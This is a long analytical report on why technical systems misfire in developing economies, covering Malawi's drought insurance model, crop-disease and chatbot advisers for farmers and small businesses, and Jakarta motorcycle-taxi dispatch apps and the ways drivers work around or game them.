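Suppose 50 mm of rain falls in every ten-day period except during a dry spell from day 31 to day 70. Maize needs 20 mm per period while it is small and while it dries off, but 50 mm per period during the 40 days in between, when it flowers and fills its grain. The 90-day variety reaches this 40-day stage on day 31, and a 130-day variety reaches it on day 71.

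| Days | Rain | Water needed by 90-day maize | Water needed by 130-day maize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 150 mm | 60 mm | 60 mm |
| 31–70 | 0 mm | 200 mm | 80 mm |
| 71–90 | 100 mm | 40 mm | 100 mm |
| 91–130 | 200 mm | none (harvested) | 140 mm |
| **Index for the season** | | **50%** | **92%** |

Both crops enter the dry spell with 50 mm of water stored in the soil. The 90-day maize needs 200 mm during those weeks, so it falls 150 mm short, which is half the 300 mm it needs for the whole season. The 130-day maize falls only 30 mm short, out of a seasonal need of 380 mm. An insurer that assumes everyone planted the 130-day maize will register a slightly dry year, even though farmers who planted the 90-day maize have lost much of their crop.

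Which variety is riskier depends on when the dry spell comes. If it runs from day 91 to day 130 instead, the 90-day maize has already been harvested and its index is 100%, while the index for the slower maize drops to 76%. Malawi's rainfall in 2015/16 was particularly bad for the short-season crop.

### A changed world, or a weak model?

With rainfall as the input and crop loss as the outcome, this was concept shift, because the same rainfall led to a different loss after farmers changed their seed. If the model had also included maize variety as an input, the change would have been covariate shift, because the relationship between rainfall, variety and crop loss had stayed the same. That is why ARC could raise the estimate so much by correcting the crop assumption.

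Farmers had switched to hybrid maize over several years, so the model's setting was already out of date when Malawi bought its insurance, and watching the 2015/16 rainfall more closely would not have revealed the error. ARC told ActionAid that data on the switch weren't available when the experts chose the settings. Reeves replies that the government and its donors had been promoting hybrid maize, so the change should not have surprised anyone. Another possible reason, suggested by an interim ARC analysis that Reeves cites, is that the experts concentrated on making the model match past droughts instead of current farming. Even a model that people tune by hand can fit old data too closely in this way.

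Farmers were not adapting to the insurer's rule. The communities that ActionAid interviewed knew nothing about ARC.

The outdated maize setting explains only part of the gap between 20,594 and 6.5 million people. Africa RiskView is meant to isolate the effect of one season's poor rain, so it leaves out people still suffering from the previous year's floods and drought, and people who can't afford maize after a bad harvest pushes up the price. In May 2016 maize cost over 60% more than its three-year average for the season. The government has to help everyone who is hungry, so a model with this narrower goal didn't meet its needs, and better crop data would not close this part of the gap.

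### ActionAid and the insurer

ARC said publicly that the "technical engine is a robust modelling platform" and that the crop assumption was wrong. VOA's *Drought Insurance 'An Experiment That Failed' in Malawi* (2017) reports that the insurer rejected ActionAid's findings.

The investigation shows that the crop assumption mattered a great deal. It also weakens one of ActionAid's criticisms, that Malawi's experts had wanted to use rain gauges but had to choose among three satellite datasets. If the satellites and gauges agreed, using gauges would probably have made little difference that year.

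The evidence that the engine is robust is much weaker. ARC already knew the estimate should be much higher when it corrected the setting, so the new estimate was not an independent test. Reeves also reports that an earlier ARC analysis tried hybrid maize, which raised the estimate but not enough to trigger a payout. ARC did not explain in its press release what changed between the two runs. Its account in a closed presentation is hard to reconcile with blaming a single input. There, ARC described the case as a "perfect storm" in which errors that usually cancel out had all pushed the same way, and said that none of the model's limitations were specific to Malawi.

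Reeves lists several limitations of the model. It ignored the actual temperature, which affects how fast crops lose water. It didn't account for water shortages doing more damage at some stages of growth than at others. The five years it used as a benchmark were mostly dry, so only two districts counted as drier than normal in 2015/16. Reeves did not rerun the model with each limitation fixed, so the report can't show how much each contributed to the failure.

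ActionAid's criticism of the process is better supported. ARC confirmed that it had no set procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay. A senior Malawian official said that ARC's secretariat had refused a review and that the government had to take its case to the board. In September, Malawi's finance minister told a newspaper that the two sides had agreed on $4 million, which suggests bargaining. ARC said there was no negotiation, only a change of reference crop.

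Reeves also calls the policy an effective economic loss for Malawi. Malawi received $3.4 million more than it paid, so this claim depends on how much more late help costs than early help, which the report doesn't calculate for this drought. The policy would be open to objection even if the model were perfect. Malawi had insured against a one-in-five-year drought, but a cost-benefit analysis that ARC had requested concluded that a regular budget is better than insurance for losses expected at least once every five years.

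### How much do the settings matter?

Bavandi's five-day review, carried out at ARC's request between November 2016 and January 2017, changed the model's settings one at a time, reran the 1984 to 2016 seasons and recorded how far the estimated losses moved. For Malawi's maize, changing the length of the growing season moved the estimates most. Changing the benchmark from five years to ten or fifteen ranked in the lower half of the changes tested by effect. This suggests that the benchmark Reeves criticises usually makes little difference, although it may have mattered more in 2015/16.

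Most changes reduced the estimated losses. The largest likely change in bad years was a fall of $115 million, apparently from shortening the growing season, although the same kind of correction raised the 2015/16 estimate about a hundredfold. A government that switches its reference crop to 90-day maize after a disaster like Malawi's may therefore receive smaller payouts in other droughts.

When Bavandi combined several changes, the estimate for years with large losses stayed within about $50 million of its default value two times out of three. The default estimate for those years averaged $78 million, so this range runs from $28 million to $128 million. Malawi's policy would pay nothing at the low end and nearly $19 million at the high end. Bavandi considers the spread fairly good given the limited data, since even mature commercial models vary by at least 30%. But the range is very wide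 for a government deciding whether to rely on the payout.

The study measured precision, meaning how stable the estimates are, and deliberately left out most of the question of accuracy. It also defined bad years as those in which the default model estimated losses above $10 million. The original settings gave less than $1 million for 2015/16, so the season that prompted the concern falls outside the group that the study used to describe the model's behaviour in large droughts.

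### After Malawi

Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016/17, though it later returned. ARC tried to improve the model, but Hillier, Ward and colleagues found in *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (2022), written for the British government, that countries were losing confidence in it. The countries complained mainly about basis risk and the difficulty of adjusting the model to local conditions. The evaluators recommended a fundamental external review.

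Two years later, Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues (2024), in *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity*, repeated that recommendation and said the review should consider alternatives to Africa RiskView where it is unsuitable. They also examined how much disagreements between the model and conditions on the ground (basis risk) delayed payouts. Across 16 drought payouts, the median wait from the end of the season to ARC's payment was 116 days. Excluding countries that had experienced such a disagreement, it was 68 days. Those countries might have been slower for other reasons too, but the evaluators identified basis risk as one of the two main sources of delay. They asked ARC to agree a standard, faster way of handling it, similar to what Malawi had lacked in 2016.

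The model's next big test was the drought of 2023/24, when southern Africa had its driest February in 100 years, according to the UN's World Food Programme (WFP). This time the model triggered payouts in four countries. ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million* (2024) gives an expected total of $62 million, including $31.8 million for Zimbabwe and $13.3 million for Zambia. Malawi's government received its $11.2 million on 2 August 2024, a little over four months after declaring a state of disaster. In 2016/17 that wait was about nine months.

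A payout doesn't prove that the model's estimate was right, only that it crossed the threshold. In Zambia, African Risk Capacity (2024) reported a modelled total of 3,564,241 affected people. Checking such a figure requires an independent count of people affected by the same drought, and even Malawi's committee had counted something broader. The payouts were also small. Zambia's government received just under $10 million, or $2.80 for each person in the modelled total, and planned to spend it on six months of cash transfers to 92,515 households.

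For the 2024/25 season, the model estimated that drought could affect up to 9 million people in Malawi, according to Capacity4dev, a European Union development website. That is roughly two-fifths of the population. Basis risk includes overestimates as well as underestimates, so this high figure needs checking against field surveys as much as the earlier estimate of 20,594 did.

### Insurance for individual farmers

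A farmer with an index policy faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because rain at the nearest weather station may differ from rain on the farm. Insurers rarely report how often this happens. The Kenyan company Britam paid 97.3 million shillings in 2025 to help more than 402,681 farmers and herders across East Africa, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). If all of them received money, the average was about 240 shillings. In an earlier Malawian scheme for groundnut growers, 9 of 1,707 farmers received payouts. These figures don't show how many insured farmers lost a crop and got nothing, or were paid after a good harvest. To measure basis risk, an insurer would have to record harvests on a sample of insured plots, including those where the index triggered no payment.

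Seed choice matters at this level too. *Multi-Site Bundling of Drought Tolerant Maize Varieties and Index Insurance* (Awondo, Kostandini and colleagues, 2019) used trials of 19 improved maize varieties at 49 sites in eight African countries, including Malawi. It combined the yields with 500 years of simulated rainfall to see how well a hypothetical rainfall policy would suit each variety. The results varied widely with the variety, the local environment and the severity of drought insured, and there was a high chance of choosing a poor contract. Only 13 sites had water stress during the trials, so most of the drought yields are predictions. The study supports the explanation of what went wrong in Malawi, but it doesn't measure basis risk in a working scheme. An insurer selling directly to farmers has an advantage over ARC because, before the season's outcome is known, it can ask each customer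 what seed they planted.

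## How well do phone-based advisers work on real farms and in small businesses?

A farmer using a phone-based adviser photographs a sick leaf or types a question, and software returns a diagnosis or advice. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kenya has only one government farm adviser (extension agent) for every 1,000 to 5,000 farmers. Even a mediocre tool could therefore be useful, if its mistakes don't cost farmers more than its good advice earns them.

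### How a classifier can learn the background

Most leaf classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image and learn any patterns that predict the label. Suppose a photographer takes all the blighted tomato leaves on a cloudy day against grey paper, and all the healthy ones on a sunny day against black paper. The network can then get every answer right from the colour of the paper alone. If the test photographs are a random sample of the same collection, paper colour still matches the label, and the network scores perfectly on those too.

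PlantVillage is a public collection of about 54,000 photographs released in 2015. Its photographers picked single leaves, laid them on a grey or black background and used one camera. The collection has 38 classes, each a crop with a particular disease or a healthy crop. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained a model on the collection. It reached 99.35% accuracy on held-out photographs, but 31.4% on 121 images from outside sources, or 38 correct answers. Giving the model the name of the crop raised the second figure to 47.9%.

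The two headline figures come from different models. For the outside images, Mohanty and colleagues used a network trained on leaves with the background removed. It had scored 99.2% on held-out photographs but failed on the outside images, even though it could not have learned the colour of the paper behind the leaves.

*Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) suggests why. Noyan trained a random forest on only eight pixels from each photograph, four from the corners and four from the middles of the edges. These pixels contain no information about disease, but the model named the right class 49.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for random guessing among the 38 classes. The same procedure on a collection of handwritten digits gave 11.7% accuracy, close to the 10% expected by chance.

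Noyan attributes the result to capture bias, meaning that the light, camera settings and collectors' habits differed from class to class. These differences affect the leaf as well as the paper behind it, so cutting out the background does not remove them. To test this, Noyan measured how blurred each cut-out leaf was and predicted the class from that number alone, with 10.0% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2.6% baseline assumes classes of equal size. PlantVillage's largest class has about a tenth of the photographs, so always guessing that class would also score about 10%. The eight-pixel result is far above either baseline.

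When a model fails in the field, its score on held-out data normally helps to show whether the model was weak or conditions had changed. The score is less informative for PlantVillage, because a model can score highly by relying on quirks found only in that collection. Mohanty and colleagues expected more photographs, and more varied ones, to solve the problem. Noyan replies that careless additions create new shortcuts. In his example, an extended collection, 31% of the classes had only field photographs and 48% had only laboratory ones, so a model could rule out many diseases just by recognising that a photograph was taken in a laboratory.

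Researchers are still studying how well these advisers work on real farms. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (2026) proposes testing each model on the original image, on the leaf alone and on the background alone. A good score on the background alone is a clear warning that the model may be relying on the background instead of the leaf, but even a model that scores badly on it may still rely on the leaf's lighting. Photographs that farmers took in their own fields are a better test, both for these models and for crop maps made from satellite images.

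### Nuru and the cassava growers

The PlantVillage project and several partners trained their app, Nuru, on more realistic photographs, using 2,756 images of cassava leaves from field sites in coastal Tanzania. The app works offline and checks for cassava mosaic disease, cassava brown streak disease and green mite damage.

*Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2020) compared the app with 60 people, ten in each group below. Everyone judged the same 170 photographs, with 15 seconds for each, and the researchers marked the answers against the consensus of ten cassava experts.

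| Who judged the photographs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Researchers trained in cassava diseases | 86% |
| Nuru, 2020 version | 65% |
| Extension officers, trained | 49% |
| Nuru, 2018 version | 40% |
| Extension officers, untrained | 32% |
| Farmers, trained | 23% |
| Researchers, untrained | 21% |
| Farmers, untrained | 12% |

The paper's abstract gives higher ranges, 40–58% for extension officers and 18–31% for farmers, but the order is the same. The test probably understates what farmers know, because on their own land they can walk round the plant and take their time. The 2020 app still scored far higher than the trained officers.

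The 2018 version's score also depended on the phone, with 30% on one and 54% on another for the same leaves. By 2020 the range across phones had narrowed to 62–68%, and the score on the only phone model tested in both years had risen from 34% to 68%.

For the field test, two researchers chose 50 cassava plants and used the Nuru app to check six leaves on each. Nuru's diagnosis from a single leaf matched the experts' diagnosis of the plant 59% of the time for mosaic disease, 56% for mite damage and 21% for brown streak. Some leaves on a sick plant show no symptoms, so using all six leaves raised the figures per plant to 93%, 93% and 73%. The app now recommends checking six leaves.

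Those per-plant figures cover only sick plants. Nuru recognised 90% of healthy leaves in the field. If it called a plant sick whenever any leaf looked sick, and its errors were independent, a healthy plant would pass with probability

0.9⁶ = 0.53,

so nearly half of healthy plants would fail. The true rate is probably lower, because errors on the same plant tend to go together and the app may combine its readings differently. But the test included only five healthy plants, far too few to tell. This matters because one standard response to either virus is to pull up infected plants while they are young.

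Nuru was also weakest at early detection. It recognised 83% of leaves from plants with moderate mosaic symptoms but only 37% from those with mild ones, and for brown streak the figures were 27% and 13%. Even experts had trouble with brown streak. When Mrisho and colleagues checked two experts' diagnoses against laboratory tests, the experts had missed 9 of 44 infected plants, mostly because the virus was producing few or no symptoms, and an infection without visible symptoms can't be detected from a photograph either.

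Extension officers in western Kenya learned little from using the Nuru app. Ordinary training raised their scores from 35% to 50%, and after two weeks of using the app they scored 50.5%.

### What a language model knows about a farm

A leaf classifier can only output a disease from its list. A large language model is trained to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, so it can cover topics from fertiliser to bookkeeping without anyone labelling examples for each one. Its information about a place depends on how much people have written about that place. People have written plenty about growing rice, but much less about which pesticides are approved in the Indian state of Bihar or what tomatoes cost in Kisumu this week.

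Language is another obstacle. Babu and Ramadugo (2026), in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, identify speech recognition and vernacular terms as key problems in building a voice adviser for Indian farmers. Unless a chatbot is connected to other data, its only information about a field is what the farmer provides, and farmers may not know which details matter. One question sent to Farmer.Chat, a chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green, consisted only of the words "Coffee spraying".

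Farmer.Chat is meant to supply the missing local knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation. The software translates a question from a language such as Swahili into English, searches a library of approved farming documents for relevant passages, has a language model write an answer from them, and translates the answer back. The developers found that translating through English worked better than generating answers directly in the farmer's language, but it adds two chances to mistranslate a local name for a pest.

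By the time of the 2024 paper, over 15,000 people had sent more than 300,000 questions. The version it describes, which used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, answered about 75% of them. Two-thirds of the failures came from gaps in the library. A language model graded a sample of answers and rated 67% highly relevant. If that sample is typical, about half of all questions (0.75 × 0.67) got a highly relevant answer.

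The grader also gave nearly 80% of answers a high score for "faithfulness", meaning that their statements agreed with the retrieved passages. A faithful answer can still be wrong if it repeats a leaflet that is outdated or was written for another region. User satisfaction isn't a reliable guide either. In one phone survey, 16 of 20 users were satisfied, but the survey covered only people who had used the chatbot in the past month, so it missed anyone who had given up on it before then. In user tests described by Rural 21, farmers trusted advice more when it matched their experience and what they had already heard, which makes it harder for a chatbot to correct a common mistake.

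### Relevant answers with missing facts

In a later Digital Green evaluation, *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), agricultural experts corrected answers to nearly 12,000 questions from farmers in Bihar. The researchers split each corrected answer into single facts, about nine on average, such as how much urea to apply to rice and how many days after transplanting. They held back 1,197 questions for testing and scored models on recall, the share of the experts' facts that appeared in the model's answer, and precision, the share of the model's facts that the experts had also given.

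| Model | Recall | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26.6% | 62.2% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 64.9% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o, after extra training on about 12,000 expert answers | 51.1% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, after extra training on 130,000 mixed examples | 58.7% | 54.9% | 90.9% |

GPT-4o nearly always addressed the question, but gave only two or three of the experts' nine facts. A farmer might be told to apply fertiliser without learning how much or when. The model's answers also had low precision, meaning they included facts that the experts had left out, but this is less worrying than it looks because those facts may be true. Outright contradictions were rare. On 200 questions about pesticides, models without special training gave about six and specially trained models gave three, too few to show that the training made the advice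 safer.

Some of the gain in recall may come from learning what these experts like to mention, since the training and test answers came from the same review process. But agronomists who compared answers blind also preferred the specially trained version of a smaller model, GPT-4o Mini, in 203 of 308 cases. More training data did not always help. GPT-4o Mini had lower recall after training on 62,000 examples, many of them machine-generated, than with no extra training.

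Training GPT-4o Mini on expert facts almost doubled its recall of those facts, but its score on a standard measure that checks statements against Wikipedia fell from 0.72 to 0.68. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues think the score fell because Wikipedia lacks the relevant knowledge, though they accept that the trained model may also make claims that are harder to verify.

### From good answers to bigger harvests

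An adviser's recall of expert facts does not measure its effect on harvests. For advice to improve a harvest, the farmer has to understand it, believe it, and be able to find and afford the inputs, and the weather has to be suitable.

The most striking claims about yields come without a comparison group. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that Virtual Agronomist, a WhatsApp service that covers more than 350,000 plots in seven African countries, has produced yield increases of 1.6 times and, at best, profit gains of "up to 4.7 times". Farmers who sign up and follow the advice may be the ones who would have invested more anyway, and a good rainy season would raise their yields with or without the app.

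Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) dealt with both problems by randomising the rollout of an older kind of digital advice service, not a chatbot, among 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India. Farmers with access learned more and followed more of the recommended practices. Their yields rose modestly, and they were much less likely to lose their crop. The benefits were concentrated in areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather, so a trial in a mild year could easily have found little benefit.

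Another trial casts doubt on a common argument for using AI, that advice works better when it is tailored to each farm. *Impacts of personalized picture-based crop advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024) compared advice based on farmers' own photographs with generic advice in India and Kenya, and reports that personalisation did not significantly improve agricultural outcomes. Better personalisation might still help, but developers can't assume that it will.

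Chatbots are only now going through such trials. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a trial of Farmer.Chat in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, that runs until March 2027. Its main outcomes are farmers' knowledge and practices; yields and income are secondary. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (AEA RCT Registry) describes a similar trial in 317 villages that runs until the end of 2027. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (AEA RCT Registry) describes a third, in 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria, which will measure yield and gross margin. Until results are available, Farmer.Chat's effect on harvests is unknown.

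### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports an experiment that measured profits among 640 Kenyan small-business owners between May and November 2023. A randomly chosen 322 received a WhatsApp business adviser that ran on GPT-4, and the other 318 received business-training guides from the International Labour Organization. Food, clothing and farming were the most common lines of business. One coffee vendor asked the adviser how to refuse credit politely, because too many customers weren't paying.

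On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. The researchers then split the businesses at the median of their earlier performance. The weaker half did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, and the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The loss is more certain than the gain. After correction for testing several effects, the p-value is 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The corrected p-value for the difference between the halves is also 0.02.

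Stronger and weaker business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while stronger ones picked advice that suited their situation.

Advice to cut prices can sound reasonable but hurt a business. If Akinyi, the tomato seller, pays 70 shillings a kilo and lowers her price from 100 to 90, her profit per kilo falls from 30 shillings to 20. She must then sell 50% more tomatoes to earn the same profit. A trader with a wide margin and few customers might gain from the same cut. The adviser can't tell these cases apart unless the owner mentions costs, and owners who know to mention them may already understand the risk.

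This explanation is plausible but less secure than the finding it explains. The researchers assigned the adviser at random, but owners chose which advice to follow. The researchers had also planned seven survey measures of possible mechanisms, including management practices and time management, and none showed a significant effect after correction. In the February 2024 version, Otis and colleagues suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder tasks, but the published version no longer supports this idea.

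The participants were not typical of the informal economy. Their average age was 26, and 53% had completed college. It is also unclear how much the comparison group was already using AI. The trial's appendix reports that 38% of that group used ChatGPT weekly, but *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, states that 80% of all participants had never used a generative AI tool. The two figures cannot both be right. If the appendix is right, the trial measured what a WhatsApp adviser adds for people who could often ask ChatGPT anyway, and the effect of AI advice compared with none might be larger, whether positive or negative. Owners reported their own revenue and profit in surveys, as they nearly always do where businesses keep few records.

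The closest thing to a replication is a trial under way in Uganda, which Anderson (2026) registered in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*. Half of a group of Kampala entrepreneurs get a language model customised to help them understand their customers and find new ones. This is narrower than general business advice, so a better result would not overturn the Kenyan one.

### Would a newer model do better?

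The systems behind these results are old by the standards of late 2026.

| Study | System tested | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mrisho and colleagues | Nuru, 2018 and 2020 versions | Correct diagnoses |
| Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues | GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 | Answers given, relevance, faithfulness |
| Singh, Ganesh and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and seven others | Expert facts stated |
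| Otis and colleagues | GPT-4 | Revenue and profit |

Current models are far more capable and very likely state more of the facts that Bihar's experts wanted. The 2026 evaluation provides only weak evidence of how much more. GPT-4o barely improved on GPT-4, and two large, newer models, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, recalled under 20% of the facts. Their answers were also relevant only about half the time, which may reflect how they handled the shared prompt more than what they knew about farming. Rerunning the 1,197 test questions on a current model would cost little, and Digital Green has released its expert answers and prompts.

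The Kenyan losses are harder to predict. With a better model, the adviser might ask Akinyi what she pays for tomatoes before suggesting a discount, which would remove one cause of harm. But its advice might also be more persuasive, and owners who struggle to tell good suggestions from bad would then follow more of both. Holtz mentions some evidence that human coaches can help owners choose which suggestions to follow. A new trial could test these possibilities by randomly assigning owners to the original GPT-4 adviser, a current model, or a current model with a coach.

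## Why do dispatch and delivery algorithms misread informal streets and drivers?

Unlike the business owners in the Kenyan trial, who were free to ignore the chatbot, a motorcycle-taxi driver who ignores an order from a dispatch algorithm can lose a bonus or have an account suspended. In Jakarta, the Indonesian firm Gojek (formerly spelled Go-Jek) and its Singaporean rival Grab dominate this work. Their drivers carry passengers, food and parcels.

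### How an app chooses a driver

Drivers can't see the exact rules at either company, but a basic dispatch system has four parts.

1. A map, stored as junctions joined by stretches of road, on which the system places each customer and each free driver.
2. Travel-time estimates. For every driver and order, the system finds the quickest route and adds up the expected time on each stretch.
3. A matching rule, which decides who gets which order.
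4. Incentives, such as a bonus for completing enough trips or a penalty for cancelling, which influence who is working and which orders they accept.

A simple matching rule gives each order a different driver, choosing the pairings that minimize the total estimated time drivers need to reach their orders.

Suppose two orders come in, one from a noodle stall and one from a train station, and two drivers, Dewi and Eko, are free. Dewi knows an unmapped alley to the stall.

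| | Minutes to the stall, on the map | Minutes to the stall, in reality | Minutes to the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewi | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Eko | 7 | 7 | 5 |

According to the map, sending Dewi to the station and Eko to the stall takes 6 + 7 = 13 minutes in total, and swapping them takes 12 + 5 = 17, so the system sends Dewi to the station. Swapping them would actually have taken 4 + 5 = 9 minutes. The matching rule found the best answer for the map's travel times, and a more sophisticated rule using the same map would do no better.

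The company could in principle learn about the alley from location data on drivers' phones. But this pairing never sends Dewi to the stall, so it produces no record of the four-minute ride. Software that cleans up this data also tends to move each point to the nearest known road, which can erase an alley that drivers use every day.

### What the map leaves out

*The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (Pulitzer Center, 2022) describes winding alleys, too narrow for cars, a block from Jakarta's main streets. Motorcycles can use many of them. Yuniar's *You have not arrived* reported that Go-Jek drivers often found digital maps more trouble than they were worth. The maps lacked short cuts for two-wheelers, according to a passage from that article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Drivers Report That Google Maps Isn’t Reliable in Indonesia*. One driver lost his phone signal halfway through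 a journey, and the navigation stopped. Pixel Envy's writer, travelling elsewhere in Indonesia, found roads missing from the map and one-way streets marked wrongly.

Customers' recorded locations can be wrong too. Someone without a street number may describe their home as the one with the blue gate behind the mosque, which a driver can find by asking a neighbour. But the matching rule requires coordinates, so it uses the customer's map pin even if the pin is on the wrong side of a railway line. If a driver loses five minutes this way on each of twelve deliveries in a day, they lose an hour of work.

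The drivers' complaints show what kinds of error occur, but not how large the errors are in metres or minutes. They also date from 2019 or earlier, and the maps have probably improved since. The companies could measure the error by comparing predicted and actual arrival times on each street. Even that would probably understate it, because the worst pins lead to cancelled orders, which have no arrival time. This is the selective labels problem again. A company would need to send someone to a random sample of pins, including those from cancelled orders, to see where the customers really were.

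Some of the information that dispatch algorithms lack is social. When the apps arrived, Jakarta's traditional motorcycle-taxi drivers sometimes defended their territory with violence. *Algorithmized Not Atomized* (Qadri, 2023) describes how app drivers formed groups that negotiated binding agreements with the traditional drivers. A travel-time estimate doesn't show which street corner is safe to wait on, or whom to talk to if there is trouble.

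### What replaced the queue

For this account, Qadri interviewed and observed 30 communities of Gojek and Grab drivers in 2019 and 2020, with 5 to 15 drivers at each interview. Qadri also interviewed 15 traditional drivers at four taxi ranks.

Before the apps, drivers could pick up passengers only at their own rank, and mostly served people within about two kilometres of it. Drivers at each rank queued and took passengers in turn. According to MIT GOV/LAB's *Streets ahead*, this queue all but guaranteed that drivers in the same group earned similar amounts. It could also waste time, because the next driver in line might not be the best placed for the trip. The apps ended both the queue and the rough equality of earnings.

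App drivers call an account *gacor* if it seems favored with a steady flow of orders. Kejo, a driver interviewed by Pulitzer Center, had a *gacor* account, but in the rainy season it brought him more food deliveries than he could manage. He refused food orders and accepted only passengers. After a week without any work, he said, the system "got it". Other drivers pay specialists to do this for them, a service called account therapy.

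An app may plausibly learn from refusals, since a company has good reason to predict which orders a driver will accept. But we can't tell from Kejo's story whether his refusals caused the change, because the mix of orders might have shifted that week anyway. Octavia (2026), in *Platform workers need more than algorithmic transparency*, describes drivers forming theories like this since 2015 or 2016, including that it helps to accept orders quickly or stay near busy places, and calls the result "situated expertise". Some of it is surely right, but drivers who can't see the rules can't easily find out which parts.

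### Where drivers wait

Drivers at one roadside meeting point, or base camp, in the Bendungan Hilir neighbourhood told Pulitzer Center that they liked it because it was close to restaurants popular with Gojek's customers. They could eat and charge their phones there while staying available for orders. Waiting there makes sense because the dispatch rule favours nearby drivers.

The drivers Qadri met chose base camps near their homes, in the middle of several drivers' routes, or where they knew a local official, not mainly to attract orders. They insisted that a base camp was a second home and not a workplace, and many visited on their days off. A driver can still wait for orders at a site the group picked for other reasons.

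Waiting near customers also has limits. The Jakarta Post's *Shelters for online ojek needed otherwise traffic further ensnarled* (2019) describes hundreds of app drivers outside Palmerah Station one morning, with motorcycles taking up two of the road's three lanes. Each driver has a reason to wait near the exit, but together they slow the traffic they all have to ride through.

The groups provide much of the help that the apps lack. By Qadri's account, their emergency service responds to accidents and robberies faster than the companies or the state. Members watch each other's live location at night and call anyone who stops moving for too long. The groups can also help with delivery problems. *How Gojek Keeps Its Gig Riders Close* (Rumengan and Le, 2024) describes a Gojek driver, Sri Winarsih, who risked a lower rating or a suspension when a customer failed to collect an order. One message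 to a WhatsApp group quickly solved the problem.

This hidden help makes the dispatch system look more reliable than it is, because a company that sees only a completed delivery has no record that its own process failed. In the doctoral thesis *Drivers of Disruption*, Qadri (2022) argues more broadly that the apps depend on this kind of human and social infrastructure.

Not all drivers take part in mutual aid groups. Inside Indonesia's *Why some ride-hailing drivers stay outside mutual aid organisations* describes drivers who gave money but little time, and others who kept away because they distrusted the groups. Qadri deliberately held the interviews at base camps, which helped in understanding the groups but was likely to miss drivers who avoid them, so the interviews can't show how many drivers have this support.

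### Repairing the system and faking trips

Drivers also changed the software with unofficial apps, for which a market developed. They call these apps *tuyul*, after a spirit in Indonesian folklore that steals money for its master. Some of the apps only enlarged the text. Others accepted orders automatically, a feature Gojek later added to its official app as "autobid", according to an article by Qadri quoted in Pixel Envy's *Gojek Drivers Use Third-Party ‘Tuyul’ Apps to Improve Their Working Conditions*.

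Gojek also briefly let drivers filter orders. Drivers say it removed the feature when too many of them filtered for the same kinds of job. A filter shows a company which jobs drivers actually want, but it leaves unpopular orders with no one to take them.

The most popular unofficial apps report a false location. They have been downloaded more than half a million times, according to the Pulitzer Center. Even if each download belonged to a different driver, that would be only about one in eight of the 4 million motorcycle drivers Qadri attributes to the two companies. Some drivers used the apps to appear to be working while they rested, because the system penalised inactivity even when they were ill. Gojek's parent company told the journalists that it offers sick pay and health insurance. Other drivers used the apps to get orders from a busy area without joining the crowd there.

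A false location does damage even though these motives are easy to sympathise with. Suppose a driver appears to be one minute from a customer but is actually six minutes away. The system picks this driver over someone two minutes away, who loses the order, and the customer waits four minutes longer. If the company then uses the trip to update its travel times, it will record six minutes for a one-minute ride and may conclude that the street is congested. A virtual queue, which lets drivers wait away from a station without losing their turn, would deal with the crowding and keep the location data accurate.

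Fake orders are a clearer case. In July 2019 police in South Tangerang, near Jakarta, arrested eight people on suspicion of fraud. The Jakarta Post's *Go-Jek prosecutes partners creating fake orders* (2019) reports that Go-Jek promised to prosecute drivers who placed fake orders or faked their location. Motorcycle drivers received a bonus of 200,000 rupiah for collecting 30 points from customers' orders. Police said the operation could make about 3 million rupiah a day, equal to fifteen of those bonuses.

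A simple calculation shows the attraction. Suppose each fake trip has a fare of 10,000 rupiah and earns one point, and the company keeps 20%. If the driver and the supposed customer are working together, the rest of the fare stays between them, so 30 trips cost them

30 × 2,000 = 60,000 rupiah.

The bonus pays 200,000, so the driver makes a profit of 140,000 without carrying any passengers. The company wanted more completed journeys, but it paid the bonus on a proxy measure that a driver could meet using two phones, without making a journey.

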